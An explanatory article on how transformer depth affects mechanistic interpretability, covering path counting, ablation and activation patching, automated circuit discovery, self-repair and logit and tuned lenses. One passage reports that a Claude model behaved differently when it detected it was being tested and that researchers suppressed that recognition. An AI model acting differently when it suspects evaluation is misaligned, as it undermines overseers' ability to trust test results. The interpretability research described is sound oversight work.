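# Interpretability and depth: what is known about understanding transformers as layers are added

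## What a deep transformer is and what understanding one would mean

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most current language models, including ChatGPT and Claude. It takes in text and produces a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It represents the text as long lists of numbers, which pass through a stack of layers, each working on what the layers below have produced. The number of layers is the network's depth, written L. The numerical weights inside the layers are learned in training rather than chosen by engineers, so nobody knows in advance what a given layer will do. Interpretability research tries to find out after training. Mechanistic interpretability, its most detailed branch, studies the internal computations that produce a model's behaviour.

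Depth makes a transformer harder to understand because each layer's computation depends on the layers before it. An explanation of layer 60, for example, relies on explanations of the 59 layers below it. How much this matters depends on what "deep" and "understanding" mean, and researchers use both terms in several senses.

### One token through one layer

A language model given the text "Alice lives in Switzerland. Bob lives with Alice. Bob lives in" has to supply the next token. This is a shorter version of the puzzles used to test language models in *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (Muşat, 2024). The model first looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a vector, a list of numbers. OpenAI's GPT-3 (*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, 2020) uses 12,288 numbers per token. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream,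 the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to.

Each layer has two parts. The first, the attention sublayer, lets each position use information from other positions. It consists of several heads that work in parallel, and each layer of GPT-3 has 96. A head multiplies the vector at every position by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It scores the query at the current position against the keys at all positions so far, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and averages the values using those weights. It then uses a fourth matrix to map the average back to the full width of the residual stream and adds the result to the stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this as moving information from the residual stream of one token to that of another.

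The MLP sublayer (for multi-layer perceptron) follows, and works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector up into a wider space, four times as wide in GPT-3, applies a nonlinear function to each number there, and multiplies the result back down. Those numbers in the wide middle are the neurons. In the notation of Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, slightly simplified, the whole layer comes to two lines:

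h′ = h + Attention(Norm(h))

h″ = h′ + MLP(Norm(h′))

Norm rescales a vector to a standard size. The next layer takes h″ as its input h. After the last layer, the model normalizes the vector once more, multiplies it by an output matrix to get a score for each token in its vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities. One run from input to prediction is called a forward pass, and it yields one token.

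The puzzle about Bob takes two lookups, from Bob to Alice and from Alice to Switzerland. The second lookup needs the result of the first, so they need separate layers. A standard transformer cannot return to an earlier layer within a forward pass, so its depth limits how many steps of computation it can perform, as Csordás and colleagues point out. A model can get around this limit by writing a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before its answer. Every token of that text becomes input to the forward passes that follow. The documentation for Kimi K3, a large model from 2026 whose weights anyone can download, shows an example in which the model lists five random numbers in its reasoning and gives the user three. If the user later asks for the other two, the model should find them in its earlier reasoning.

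Because both sublayers only add to the stream, the final vector is a plain sum:

h_L = h₀ + (attention₁ + MLP₁) + (attention₂ + MLP₂) + … + (attention_L + MLP_L)

For GPT-3, the sum has 193 terms: the original embedding and two contributions from each of 96 layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, call this additive view central to mechanistic interpretability because it lets researchers ask how much each component contributed to an output. Normalization complicates this only mildly, since for a fixed input it mostly reweights the terms. The larger problem is that the terms depend on one another. The MLP in layer 60, for example, computes its contribution as a nonlinear function of everything the lower layers have written. The sum therefore shows how much that MLP added but doesn't explain why it made that particular contribution.

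### Features, superposition and circuits

To explain a contribution, researchers need units that mean something. Some single neurons can serve as these units. One might respond strongly to the word "blue" and to nothing else, for example. But many neurons respond to several concepts with no evident connection, so researchers have moved to features, which are properties of the input or of the computation that the network represents, often as directions in the space of activations (the numbers a network produces while running). Barez and colleagues require that a feature's activation predict the presence of the concept, and that changing the activation change the model's behaviour in the corresponding way. Even if a feature meets both conditions, the model may represent the same concept elsewhere too. For example, a direction that controls whether a model refuses a request may be one of several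 places where the model represents refusal.

According to the superposition hypothesis, neurons are so mixed because a network stores many more features than it has dimensions, by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. Depth adds to the crowding, because more neurons communicate through the same residual stream. Each MLP has about four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculated that at layer 25 of a 50-layer transformer, there are therefore 100 neurons per stream dimension in the earlier layers and another 100 in the later ones. They expected such bottlenecks to be unusually hard to interpret. At GPT-3's midpoint, the same calculation gives 192 neurons per dimension on either side.

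Superposition is still a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues note that mixed neurons can arise even in networks with no more features than neurons, and that the tools used to extract clean features from large models can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition. The count of neurons per dimension does not depend on the hypothesis, but it shows only how much could compete for space in the stream, not how much a trained model stores there.

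A circuit is a set of connected components or features that together carry out an identifiable computation. The standard small example is the induction head, which continues a repeated pattern by predicting b after "… a b … a". A head in an earlier layer adds to b's position the information that a came just before it. At the second a, a head in a later layer attends to a position with that information and copies the b. Elhage and colleagues found that induction heads develop only in models with at least two attention layers. Studying the later head alone would show that it attends to b, but not why.

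### How deep published models are

Several developers have published their models' layer counts, which show what "deep" means in practice. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, by Radford, Wu and colleagues, describes four sizes of OpenAI's GPT-2, and GPT-3 came in eight. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) covers Meta's open-weight family, and DeepSeek-AI's report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) covers two recent Chinese models. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports a layer count for Kimi K3 from its released configuration, which matches the count on Kimi's model card.

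| Model | Parameters | Layers | Width (numbers per token) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, smallest | 117 million | 12 | 768 | Radford and colleagues |
| GPT-2, largest | 1.5 billion | 48 | 1,600 | Radford and colleagues |
| GPT-3, largest | 175 billion | 96 | 12,288 | *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 32 | 4,096 | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* |
| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 80 | 8,192 | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* |
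| Llama 3 405B | 405 billion | 126 | 16,384 | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 43 | 4,096 | *DeepSeek-V4* |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 61 | 7,168 | *DeepSeek-V4* |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 93 | 7,168 | Kimi |

Depth has grown far less than size. Kimi K3 has roughly 1,800 times as many parameters as the largest GPT-2 but not quite twice as many layers, and it is slightly shallower than GPT-3, from 2020. Much of the extra size came from making layers larger. The DeepSeek and Kimi models replace the single MLP with a mixture of experts, a large set of alternative MLPs from which each token uses only a few (16 of 896 in Kimi K3). Greater depth still seems to help. Csordás and colleagues compared 132 openly available base models and found that deeper ones generally scored better on benchmarks, even after controlling for other measures of scale, though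 with diminishing returns.

The newest models in the table also depart from the simple addition in the equations above. DeepSeek-V4 keeps four parallel copies of the residual stream and blends them between layers with a small matrix that it computes from its input. A contribution from layer 5 is therefore multiplied by all the blending matrices in between before it reaches the top. In Kimi K3, according to the announcement by Kimi (2026), layers retrieve selectively from earlier layers' representations instead of simply accumulating them all. Much interpretability work relies on the sum of 2L + 1 terms, which needs input-dependent weights to describe either design.

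### Three ways for layers to grow without bound

The most literal way to make a network deeper is to add distinct layers, each with its own weights. Each new layer adds heads and neurons to explain. Llama 3 8B has 1,024 attention heads, while the 405B model has 16,128 because it has four times as many layers and each layer is wider. Adding layers also makes some new tasks possible. Muşat generalized the puzzle about Bob to chains of D lookups and proved, under a simplified model of attention, that a transformer needs at least log₃(2D) layers to follow one. Five lookups need at least three layers, and a hundred need at least five. Real networks can be expected to need more. When Muşat trained small transformers with one to eight layers on the task, later links of a chain did require more layers.

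Depth can also grow by repetition. A looped transformer applies the same block of layers several times within one forward pass, so running a block of ten layers twelve times gives a depth of 120. More repetitions lengthen the sequence of intermediate states but add no new weights to explain.

Mathematicians use "deep" in another sense when they let the number of layers, L, go to infinity. In the usual construction, each layer's contribution shrinks as L grows, so that the total stays finite. Radford and colleagues used a similar scaling in GPT-2, multiplying the starting weights of its residual layers by 1/√N, where N is the number of those layers. If N contributions are independent and equally large, the variance of their sum grows in proportion to N, and the factor 1/√N cancels that growth. The limit is useful to the extent that networks with a hundred layers resemble it, and GPT-2's scaling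 guarantees a resemblance only at the start of training.

A result about one of these cases may not hold for the others. For example, a theorem that assumes vanishingly small steps does not apply to a looped model that changes its state substantially on every pass.

### Three things people mean by understanding

The most modest aim is to read what a layer represents. A researcher might train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property of the text from the residual stream, or use a lens, a method that turns the stream at an intermediate layer into words or token predictions. Success shows that the information is present, but it takes an intervention to show that the model uses it. A deeper model has more layers to read, and a method that works at layer 10 may fail at layer 50 if the two layers represent information differently. If each layer can be read by itself, though, doubling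 the number of layers only about doubles the work.

Tracing how a particular output came about is harder, because the explanation has to connect layers. In 2021 Elhage and colleagues took what they called very preliminary steps towards reverse-engineering transformers, using toy models with at most two layers and no MLPs. A model with no layers can only predict the next token from the current one. One attention layer lets it also use one earlier token, and a second lets it form induction heads. Elhage and colleagues wrote that they remained "a very long way" from fully reverse-engineering large models. Depth makes tracing harder because information can pass through or skip any layer, so the number of possible routes grows much faster than the number of layers. According to Barez and colleagues, most current methods find the computation behind one specific token, and summarizing behaviour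 that unfolds over many tokens remains difficult.

Some deeper networks can still be traced. Muşat worked out by hand the circuits of three 12-layer transformers trained on chains of three lookups. Only four heads in each model were useful, and from the second of those four onwards the circuits differed considerably between models. A 24-layer model trained on chains of four used heads in layers 14 and 21 to 24. Depth alone therefore does not make a transformer impossible to understand. But these were toy models with one head per layer, trained on a single artificial task, and they left most of their layers unused. A commercial model trained on a wide range of data is much more likely to use its layers.

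The most demanding aim is a complete account of the network, one that predicts what it will do on inputs nobody has tried. Barez and colleagues call this programme ambitious interpretability. Its supporters argue that only full understanding can rule out hidden failures, and they want circuits that are both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour and can replace the model with no loss of performance. Depth matters most for this aim, because a complete account must cover every layer and a small mistake about a low layer carries into the explanation of every layer above it. Even the circuit traced in Muşat's 24-layer toy model falls slightly short of this standard. The model's error rose from 0.031 to 0.045 after the ablations that tested the circuit, so the circuit captured most but not quite all of what the network did.

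Many researchers have a more modest goal. Proponents of what Barez and colleagues call pragmatic interpretability look for whatever knowledge helps with a concrete safety problem. For example, Anthropic's researchers found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved differently when it detected signs that it was being tested. They identified a direction in its activations that suppressed this recognition, which let them observe how the model behaved without it. This work neither required nor produced a layer-by-layer account of how the model recognizes a test.

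## Tracing a computation through many layers

To trace how a model arrived at an output, a researcher has to find the components that mattered and the routes information took between them. Elhage and colleagues introduced path expansion, a way to list all the possible routes in simplified transformers that have attention heads but no MLPs or normalization.

### From layers to paths

For a given input, take each head's attention weights as fixed. What remains of the head is linear, so its output for a sum of inputs is the sum of its outputs for each input. A one-layer model with H heads then comes to

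logits = U (1 + h₁ + h₂ + … + h_H) E

Here E turns tokens into vectors, each h is one head, and U turns the final vector into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The 1 stands for the residual stream, which carries the vector past the layer unchanged. Multiplying out the bracket gives 1 + H terms. One term is the direct path from token to output, and each of the others goes through a single head.

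For two layers, write A for the sum of the heads in the first layer and B for the sum of the heads in the second:

logits = U (1 + B)(1 + A) E = UE + UAE + UBE + UBAE

UE is again the direct path. UAE and UBE each contain H paths through a single head. UBAE contains H² paths, one for each pair of a first-layer head and a second-layer head that moves the first head's output. That makes 1 + 2H + H² paths, or (1 + H)². Elhage and colleagues call each pair a virtual attention head because it has its own attention pattern, which is the product of the two heads' patterns. For example, if both heads attend to the previous token, the pair moves information from two tokens back.

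Each additional layer multiplies the number of paths by 1 + H, because every existing path can skip the new layer or go through any one of its H heads. A model with L layers therefore has (1 + H)^L paths. The table applies the formula to the attention heads of two real models.

| | Growth with depth | Smallest GPT-2 (12 layers of 12 heads) | GPT-3 (96 layers of 96 heads) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Linear | 144 | 9,216 |
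| Pairs of heads in different layers | Quadratic | 9,504 | 42 million |
| Chains of three heads | Cubic | 380,160 | 126 billion |
| All paths | Exponential | About 2 × 10¹³ | About 10¹⁹¹ |

A thirteenth layer would give the smaller model 12 more heads and 13 times as many paths. Tiberi, Mignacco and colleagues (2024) point out in *Dissecting the Interplay of Attention Paths in a Statistical Mechanics Theory* that the number of parameters grows linearly with depth, while the number of attention paths grows exponentially. But all the paths in the smaller model are built from the same 144 heads, so learning what one head does reveals something about every path through it. Many paths may also contribute very little. Tiberi and colleagues, working with a simplified transformer, used their theory to identify less relevant heads and shrank a trained network by removing them.

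Elhage and colleagues found a way to check whether long paths matter that takes little compute. They run the model and record its attention patterns. Then they run it again with those patterns fixed and no head output added to the stream, which leaves only the direct path. They save what each head would have added. On the next run they add in the saved outputs, which allows paths through one head, and save the new outputs. Each further run lengthens the permitted paths by one head, and the drop in the model's prediction error shows how much paths of that length contribute together. In a two-layer model, they found that paths through two heads contributed little, but they suspected that such paths matter more in larger models.

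This expansion treats the attention patterns as fixed, but in a deep model those patterns also depend on earlier layers. The query and the key of a second-layer head are each a sum of 1 + H terms, one for the original token and one for each first-layer head. The score that compares them expands into (1 + H)² terms, or 169 with 12 heads per layer. Induction heads rely on one of these terms, in which an earlier head has written the identity of the previous token into the key. A researcher who looked only at the paths from input to logits would miss this term.

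MLPs prevent an exact expansion. Suppose a neuron outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, and that one path sends it 3 while another sends it −2. The neuron outputs 1. Separately, the paths would have produced 3 and 0, which do not add up to 1, and there is no single correct way to divide the 1 between them. The last MLP is easier to analyse because its neurons affect the logits linearly, apart from the final normalization. For earlier layers, a researcher has to work out how each MLP affects the MLPs after it, and Elhage and colleagues note that this makes their approach more difficult as a network gets deeper.

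Normalization causes a milder problem. Elhage and colleagues note that it reweights the paths at every layer, which makes paths through different sets of layers harder to compare. The path counts in the table therefore describe only the attention part of each model. In a complete transformer, researchers can still count paths, but they cannot write the output as a sum with one term per path.

### The case that short paths do most of the work

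The main argument that all these paths might not matter much comes from image recognition. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) studied residual networks, which add each module's output to a running vector as transformers do. Their main example had 110 layers grouped into 54 modules. A path can go through or skip each module, so there are 2⁵⁴ paths, of which "54 choose k" go through exactly k modules. The average path goes through 27 modules, and more than 95% of paths go through 19 to 35.

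Veit and colleagues then deleted modules from the trained network. Deleting any layer of VGG, an older network with no skip connections, reduced its accuracy to chance. In the residual network, deleting a single module made no noticeable difference, except for a few modules that reduce the resolution of the image. Each deletion removes half of the paths through the network and leaves the rest intact. Error rose smoothly as they deleted more modules, and also when they shuffled the order of the modules. This is how an ensemble, a group of models that vote, behaves as it loses members. But error reached around 20% with 10 modules deleted, compared with about 6% for the full network, and performance dropped severely with 20 deleted.

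Veit and colleagues measured how much of the gradient, the signal used to adjust each weight during training, reached the input along paths of different lengths. They sampled paths of every length, measured the gradient along each, and multiplied it by the number of paths of that length. The gradient along a path shrank roughly exponentially with its length. Almost all of the total came from paths through 5 to 17 modules, which make up only 0.45% of all paths. To check that the longer paths were unnecessary for training, they trained a new network using only 23 randomly chosen modules at each step. Its error was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for normal training, and the difference was not statistically significant.

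Other work from the same year partly supports this picture. In *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016), a 14-layer network with ten parallel functions in each block had an error of 6.42% on the same image benchmark, compared with 6.37% for a 110-layer network with as many parameters. But Littwin and Wolf (2016), in *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks*, argued from a mathematical model that the ensemble at first consists mostly of paths shorter than half the network's depth, then becomes "deeper and deeper" during training.

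These results show that a count of paths can greatly overstate how much there is to explain, but they apply only partly to transformers. Veit and colleagues' paths cluster around half the network's depth because each module offers two options, to enter or to skip. A transformer layer with 12 heads offers 13 options, and only one of them skips the layer, so the average path in the smallest GPT-2 goes through about 11 of its 12 layers. Short paths can dominate in such a model only if each long path carries very little weight. Another limit is that gradient measures what drives learning, which may differ from what produces a given answer. In the chain puzzles that Muşat studied, the answer depends on several heads working in sequence, however many other routes exist. Experiments that skip layers in current language models test more directly whether short paths dominate.

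### Intervening on one part at a time

Nobody can inspect 10¹³ paths one by one, so researchers change one part of the model and observe the effect. The simplest such experiment is ablation, which removes a component's output during a forward pass by replacing it with zeros, its average over many texts, or its value on an unrelated text (resample ablation). If the model's answer gets worse, the model was using that component.

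Activation patching is more precise because it swaps in a value from a chosen second prompt. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates it with two prompts and three forward passes. The first pass runs "The Eiffel Tower is in", which leads to "Paris", and saves the activations. The second runs "The Colosseum is in", which leads to "Rome". The third runs the Colosseum prompt again but replaces the activation at one layer and one position with the saved one. If the output shifts towards "Paris", that activation was enough to change the answer in this context. If nothing changes, the relevant information was elsewhere. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that the technique is also called causal tracing, interchange intervention and resample ablation.

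Patching an activation shows that it matters, but not how its effect reaches the output. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes path patching, which helps trace that route by intervening on connections between components. A researcher replaces what head A sends to head B while every other component still receives A's original output. If the model's answer changes, the connection from A to B matters. For an induction head, this test could show that it uses an earlier head's output specifically to compute its keys.

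Changing one place at a time can also miss effects that appear only when two places change together. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) calculates the size of this gap for an idealized case where the output is a cubic polynomial of the activations at several places. With two places, the polynomial has ten coefficients. Varying each activation alone, with the other at its normal value, determines only seven combinations of these coefficients. The other three, or 30%, go undetected. With five places, the undetected share rises to 71.4%. These figures assume linear-plus-constant connections, and normalization or attention changes which interactions go undetected. But a deeper model has more places that can interact, so the problem is likely to grow with depth.

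### Automated circuit discovery and its cost

Researchers originally found circuits by running these experiments by hand, choosing each one in the light of the last. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) introduced an algorithm, ACDC, that runs them systematically:

1. The researcher chooses a behaviour, a set of prompts that produce it, a set of altered prompts that do not, and a measure of the output.
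2. The program represents the model as a graph whose nodes are heads and MLPs and whose edges are the connections between them.
3. Starting at the output and working back towards the input, it replaces what passes along one edge with the value from an altered prompt.
4. If the output barely changes, it deletes the edge for good. Otherwise it keeps the edge.
5. It repeats this for every remaining edge, and what is left at the end is the proposed circuit.

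According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), ACDC most often measures the change in output by KL divergence, which compares the model's whole probability distribution before and after each intervention. ACDC recovered most of the circuits researchers had already found by hand in small models. It also produced a first outline of how the smallest GPT-2 chooses between gendered pronouns.

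The amount of computation depends on what the program tests. Patching each head once takes 144 forward passes in the smallest GPT-2 and 9,216 in GPT-3, for one pair of prompts and without separating positions. Testing the connections between heads takes one pass for each pair in the table above, or about 16 minutes for the smaller model and seven weeks for the larger one at ten passes a second. Testing connections to and from MLPs, or testing a head's query, key and value separately, would add more passes. Each pass also takes longer in a deeper model. If the number of layers doubles and each layer stays the same size, a sweep of all heads takes about four times as much computation, and a sweep of all connections about eight times as much.

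The compute required grows steeply but not exponentially, because the program tests individual connections instead of whole paths. This approach assumes that connections can be tested one at a time, given those already removed. Testing every possible set of heads would take 2¹⁴⁴ runs even in the smallest GPT-2, and complexity theorists have proved that some versions of the search for an ideal circuit have no efficient general solution. Attribution graphs, a newer approach, trace the computation in a more readable copy of the model, but the copy introduces its own errors.

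### Using gradients in place of experiments

*RelP* (2025) describes patching every component of a large model as computationally prohibitive. Attribution patching avoids most of the cost with an estimate:

estimated effect ≈ (patched activation − original activation) × gradient

The gradient measures how fast the output changes as the activation moves slightly from its original value. One backward pass computes all the gradients at once, so one forward pass on each prompt and one backward pass give an estimate for every component. The computation required then grows only in proportion to the model's depth.

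The estimate is good if the output responds roughly linearly to the patch. Attention often breaks this condition. Elhage and colleagues give the example of an induction head that attends to one token with near certainty. A small change to the key barely affects the attention weights, so the gradient is close to zero and the method assigns the token little importance, although the head depends on it completely. *RelP* replaces the gradient with a quantity that redistributes the output score backwards through the layers, keeping the total constant. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses a version that treats the attention pattern and the normalization scale as constants in the backward pass. This should remove some of the distortion, but it also leaves out the effects of changing where a head attends. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction instead.

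Depth may also make gradients less informative. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) found that in a deep network without skip connections, the gradient changes so erratically from one input to the next that it resembles white noise. They called such gradients shattered.

Balduzzi and colleagues counted paths through networks of neurons that output zero for negative inputs, with random starting weights. They assumed that in each layer, half the neurons are active for any given input and a quarter are active for both of any two inputs. The gradient is a sum over paths through active neurons, so two inputs' gradients are correlated only to the extent that the inputs share active paths. At each layer, half of the paths that are active for one input are also active for the other, so after L layers the correlation between the gradients is 1/2^L.

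A skip connection adds a path that is active for both of the inputs being compared. In a basic residual network, each layer multiplies the variance of the gradient by 1 + 1 = 2 and the covariance between the gradients at two inputs by 1 + ½ = 3/2. The correlation is therefore multiplied by ¾ at each layer, and after L layers it is (¾)^L. With batch normalization, which rescales activations using averages over many inputs, the correlation falls far more slowly, roughly as 1/(β√L), where β is a constant that scales down each layer's contribution.

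| Network | Correlation after L layers | L = 24 | L = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skip connections | 1/2^L | 0.00000006 | 8 × 10⁻³¹ |
| Residual, no normalization | (¾)^L | 0.001 | 3 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Residual, batch normalization, β = 1 | About 1/√L | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Balduzzi and colleagues were studying why deep networks are hard to train, but their result also matters for attribution patching. If the gradients at two similar inputs have almost nothing in common, the gradient at one doesn't reliably predict what happens when a patch moves an activation from one value to the other. However, the theorems cover untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expected shattering to decrease during training. Transformers also have skip connections, which reduce the problem considerably, and use a different kind of normalization. The slow decline in the last row probably describes transformers better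 than the exponential ones do, though it wasn't measured in a trained language model. The failure with saturated attention is better supported, and it can happen in a model with only two layers.

### When later layers compensate

Ablation can also mislead in deep models, because later layers can make up for what a researcher removes. The standard example is a circuit in the smallest GPT-2 that completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Three attention heads known as name movers copy "Mary" to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ablating them changes the gap between the logits for "Mary" and "John", originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads take over. Ablating the backups as well does 1.9 times the damage expected from the separate effects of all these heads.

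In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar behaviour in a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter language model. They compared two measures of a layer's importance on 1,209 factual prompts. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the predicted token. The total effect is how much that logit falls when they ablate the layer and let all later layers respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because an ablation can also disrupt later layers.

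McGrath and colleagues identified two causes of this compensation. First, a later attention sublayer can contribute more than usual when an earlier one is ablated, as layer 20's did when they ablated layer 18's. They named this the Hydra effect. Second, late MLPs normally lower the logit of the predicted token, and they lowered it less when the attention layers that supported that token were ablated. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they made up for about 70% of what the ablation removed. Ablating early layers, by contrast, had large total effects but almost no direct ones, because early layers work mainly through the layers above them.

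An earlier explanation for backup heads was dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. McGrath and colleagues ruled it out as a necessary cause, since they found the effect in a model trained without dropout. They had set out to automate ablation studies, and they warned that the effect complicates this, because a program that ranks components by how much damage their removal causes will underrate the ones that have backups. The ranking will still be somewhat informative, because the compensation is usually incomplete.

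Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the tests to single heads and ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. For example, if a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has repaired 0.3. They found self-repair in many later layers across several model families, but the amount varied widely from token to token and sometimes exceeded the direct effect that was removed. They attributed perhaps 30% of it to the final normalization. Removing a head often makes the residual stream shorter, so the normalization divides by a smaller number and amplifies everything that remains. They concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear explanation.

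Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, disagree. They argue that the components which seem to step in were already working against the removed signal, and that ablation just releases their opposition. To test this, they adjusted the signal gradually instead of deleting it. They gave four language models true and false statements, found the one or two neurons in each that carried about half of the verdict, and moved those neurons' activations in steps from their normal value to the value for the opposite verdict. If backups switch on only after a failure, their contribution should stay flat and then jump. If they are counterweights, it should change in a straight line:

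contribution of a later component = constant + γ × strength of the signal

A component with a negative γ is a counterweight. Of the 81 later components that Ahmad and colleagues tested, 68 responded measurably to the signal, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted to three signal strengths predicted the components' contributions at strengths in between, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. Normalization explained at most 4.5% of the compensation in these tests. Rushing and Nanda found 30%, but they studied whole heads on general text, while Ahmad and colleagues studied individual neurons and similar components on a single task.

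*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence that layers often oppose one another in normal operation. In five of seven model families, the vectors that neighbouring layers add to the residual stream tended to point in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, while those from layers further apart did not. When Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction to match. The pattern was absent early in training and grew stronger as training continued. It cannot account for all self-repair, however, because GPT-2 has backup heads but does not show the pattern.

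Self-repair does not necessarily get worse as models grow. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, compared six sizes of Pythia, a family of models trained on the same data in the same order, using sentences like the one about Mary and John. They split the damage into exact parts:

harm at the output = contribution removed − released suppression − backup response − normalization change

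Released suppression comes from heads that normally reduce the logit of the predicted name, similar to the counterweights Ahmad and colleagues describe. When Gupta and colleagues removed 0.5 logits of direct contribution from the 410-million-parameter model, the rest of the network restored about 0.55. In the 12-billion-parameter model, about 0.38 of the 0.5 was not restored. Ablation was therefore a much better guide to a head's importance in the larger model, at least for this circuit. The models differ in width as well as depth, so this result does not isolate the effect of depth.

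Gong and colleagues find backup heads, where they exist, by removing each head twice, first from the intact model and then from a model whose main heads are already gone. Backups are the heads whose removal does much more damage the second time. In the smallest GPT-2, this method ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Gong and colleagues also proved that a completely dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component under any score that uses only the intact model. Real backups may be easier to spot than the theorem implies, since Ahmad and colleagues found that the alignment between two components' weights partly predicts how strongly they are coupled.

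The method needs only about two forward passes per candidate on each prompt, so the number of passes grows linearly with the number of heads. But a researcher has to know the main heads before looking for their backups, and repeat the search for each new set of main heads. Adding the heads it found to the known circuit also closed only about half of the gap between how the circuit and the full model behave under ablation, reducing Gong and colleagues' measure of incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24.

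## Whether representations keep their meaning from layer to layer

A researcher who has traced an answer to a head in layer 40 still has to work out what information that head passed on. This is much easier if every layer represents information in the same way. Suppose instead that each layer of a 60-layer model used a different direction in the residual stream to represent France. Finding the direction at layer 10 wouldn't help researchers find it at layer 50, and they would have to decode each layer separately.

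The transformer's design gives some reason to expect representations to keep their meaning across layers. If an MLP in layer 10 adds a vector that represents France, that vector stays in the residual stream at layer 50 unless something in between cancels it. An attention head in layer 50 can use the vector only by reading from the direction in which layer 10 wrote it. But a layer in between could also erase the vector and write the same information in another direction, so researchers have had to test whether trained models do this.

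### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The last step of a forward pass turns the final vector into a probability for every token. The logit lens applies that step to the vector at an earlier layer ℓ, as though the remaining layers did nothing:

logit lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(U Norm(h_ℓ))

Here U is the model's output matrix and softmax converts scores into probabilities. The blog post *interpreting GPT* introduced this method in 2020 and applied it to the largest GPT-2. The results mostly made sense, though very early layers sometimes gave nonsense. Later layers gave words of the right part of speech, and by the middle layers the model's final prediction usually ranked high. For example, after "We train GPT-3, an aut", the lens showed "oreceptor" before the final prediction, "oregressive".

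A network in which every layer rotated the stream before using it could make exactly the same predictions as GPT-2, but the lens would show only noise. The post offers two reasons why GPT-2 might keep roughly the same directions throughout. First, each layer adds to its input, so a direction stays the same unless the layer learns to change it. Second, training usually penalizes the squares of the weights, which favours many small changes over one large one. For example, the total penalty is 10 for ten changes of size 1, but 100 for one change of size 10.

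The lens also clearly failed in some cases. The input word seemed to vanish almost immediately after the first layer, and some early layers produced unrelated words such as "Garland". In a passage that used the phrase "when people say plasma" twice, the model correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the lens showed this only in the very last layers. The model must have kept information about the earlier word in a form the lens could not decode.

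These failures have two natural explanations. Early layers might represent the same concepts in different directions than later layers do, which researchers call representational drift. Or they might hold information that does not correspond to any next word, such as the current word's part of speech. In that case, even a perfect translation into output words would look like nonsense.

The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects for drift with a learned translation at each layer:

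tuned lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(U Norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ))

Training adjusts the matrix A_ℓ and the vector b_ℓ to bring the lens's prediction as close as possible to the model's final prediction. If A_ℓ is the identity matrix and b_ℓ is zero, the result is the logit lens. In the largest GPT-2, each matrix has 1,600 × 1,600 entries, or about 2.6 million, and every additional layer needs its own matrix. The work of correcting for this kind of drift therefore grows in proportion to depth, which is manageable.

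### Matching features across layers

Lenses translate a whole vector into words. To follow individual features, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to express each activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. They usually train a separate one for each layer, so a feature at layer 10 has no built-in link to any feature at layer 11. Researchers can match features afterwards by pairing those that point in similar directions or respond to the same text. Balcells and colleagues studied the relations between features in adjacent layers in 2024, and Lawson and colleagues trained a single dictionary on vectors from all layers in 2025.

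A crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues proposed in 2024, learns one set of features for several layers at once. It approximates the vector at each layer as

h_ℓ ≈ b_ℓ + f₁d₁,ℓ + f₂d₂,ℓ + f₃d₃,ℓ + …

Feature 1 has the same strength, f₁, at every layer, but its direction at layer ℓ, d₁,ℓ, can differ between layers. Training rewards accurate reconstruction at every layer and penalizes using many features at once. If information about France persists from layer 10 to layer 50, a researcher has one feature to interpret instead of 41 and can see how its direction changes.

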